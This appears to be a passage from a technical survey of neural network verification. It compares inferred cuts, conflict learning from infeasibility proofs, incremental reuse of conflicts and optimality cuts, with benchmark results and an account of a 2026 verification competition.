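| Benchmark | No cuts | Solver cuts | Inferred cuts | Inferred cuts, several trees | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0 | 70.5 | 76.5 | 76.5 | 75.5 |
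| CIFAR, CNN-B-Adv | 47.5 | 49.0 | 52.0 | 52.5 | 54.5 |
| oval22 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 86.7 |
| cifar100 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 62.5 | 61.5 | 62.5 |
| tinyimagenet | 67.5 | 67.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |

Inferred cuts improved the results on all five benchmarks. On cifar100 and tinyimagenet, which have the largest networks, CPLEX produced no cuts, while BICCOS inferred more than 120 per problem on average. On oval22, solver-generated cuts helped more than inferred ones, and using both helped most.

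The evidence for multi-tree search is weaker. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* reports a significant improvement from it, but in this table it gained half a percentage point on one benchmark and did worse on two others. Most of the improvement on CNN-B-Adv came from the basic inferred cuts.

### Learning from infeasibility proofs

Another group of verifiers uses a technique from SAT solvers, programs that decide whether any true/false assignment satisfies a list of logical conditions. When a SAT solver reaches a dead end, it records a conflict, a set of choices that can't all be correct. In a neural network verifier, the choices are neuron states, and a dead end is a subproblem in which every input has a positive margin.

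*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) suggested that Farkas certificates could supply these conflicts. *DeepCDCL* (2024) used more computation, solving additional linear programs to shorten conflicts. It did this in a separate thread and kept the results in a pool that several solvers could share.

*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) reads the conflict directly from the proof. Its verifier combines the SAT solver CaDiCaL with the verifier Marabou. When Marabou finds a subproblem infeasible, its certificate combines the constraints into a contradiction that depends on certain variable bounds. If one of these bounds came from fixing a neuron's state, the algorithm adds that state to the conflict. If Marabou deduced the bound from other facts, the algorithm examines the proof of that deduction in the same way. Bounds from the original problem add nothing to the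 conflict. The result is essentially a combinatorial Benders cut.

On problems without a counterexample, PICID was 2.3 to 5 times faster on average than a version of Marabou that writes proofs in the same format. On problems with a counterexample, PICID ranged from slower than Marabou to 2.9 times faster. PICID also uses a different search method, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the conflicts.

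NeuralSAT, which also learns conflicts, solved more problems than PICID and was faster. On networks for aircraft collision avoidance, it proved that 135 of 180 problems have no counterexample, compared with 95 for PICID without parallel processing. Isac and colleagues attribute the difference to NeuralSAT's approximate bounding methods, which are harder to certify. However, PICID produced more proofs than NeuralSAT, and its proofs took much less time to check.

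### Reusing conflicts for related problems

Verification often involves a series of similar problems. For example, a verifier may test one radius after another to find the largest at which a network is robust. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) keep the conflicts from earlier problems to use in later ones.

A conflict remains valid if the new problem allows only a subset of the old inputs and counts only a subset of the old outputs as errors. If no input within a radius of 0.1 can have certain neuron states and a margin of zero or less, no input within 0.05 can either. The reverse does not follow, so conflicts found at one radius are reused only at smaller ones. A SAT solver checks the reused conflicts at every node and may reject the node or deduce the states of further neurons.

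Elsaleh and colleagues tested this in Marabou on 1,000 handwritten digits. The average time to determine the robustness radius fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, and the number of digits completed within the time limit rose from 160 to 185. Marabou recorded about 107 conflicts per task, but inherited conflicts allowed it to reject a node or fix a neuron only about 8 times.

In a second test, the verifier split difficult input regions in half and reused each region's conflicts in both halves. On 491 problems from a spacecraft docking system, the average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds. The benefit was small when the verifier searched for the pixels that determine a classification. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced any reusable conflicts, and the final sets of pixels were less than 1% smaller.

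Optimality cuts could carry over to larger radii as well as smaller ones. As with improved neuron bounds, the multipliers stay dual-feasible when the radius changes, so the verifier only has to recompute the cut's constant and penalties, including new penalties for neurons that become unstable. If both inputs of the small network range from −r to r, its two cuts become

η ≥ 2.5 − 2r − 2r·(1 − y1) − 2r·(1 − y2) and η ≥ 2.5 − 2r·(y1 + y2).

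Together they prove a margin of at least 2.5 − 2r for every pattern. Two linear programs solved at r = 1 therefore prove robustness for every radius below 1.25, which is the exact limit.

### Optimality cuts and the 2026 competition

The latest verification competition, in July 2026, ranked 13 tools. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck took the top two places, followed by PyRAT in third and NeuralSAT in fourth. The regular track had 3,373 problems. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, with no bonus for speed.

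The winner's description lists GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, and NeuralSAT's description includes conflict learning. None of the 13 descriptions mentions Benders decomposition or optimality cuts. The inequalities that BICCOS and the SAT-based verifiers learn are no-good cuts for partial assignments, which don't contain a bound on the margin.

There is still room for improvement. While preparing one of the benchmarks, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems from networks trained for robustness. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, the verifier left 2,994 undecided, including 14% of the problems for one network.

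Adding unrounded optimality cuts to α,β-CROWN's relaxation should not improve the best possible bound at any node, because of the equivalence with the linear relaxation, so the multiplier β of each cut could stay at zero. But gradient ascent stops after a limited number of steps (20 in some BICCOS tests), and a redundant cut might help it reach a good bound sooner.

The prediction changes if the verifier rounds the cuts first, as the example with y1 + y2 ≤ 1 shows. It also changes if the cuts come from constraints, such as the inequalities of Anderson and colleagues or tighter neuron bounds, that are stronger than those in the verifier's relaxation.
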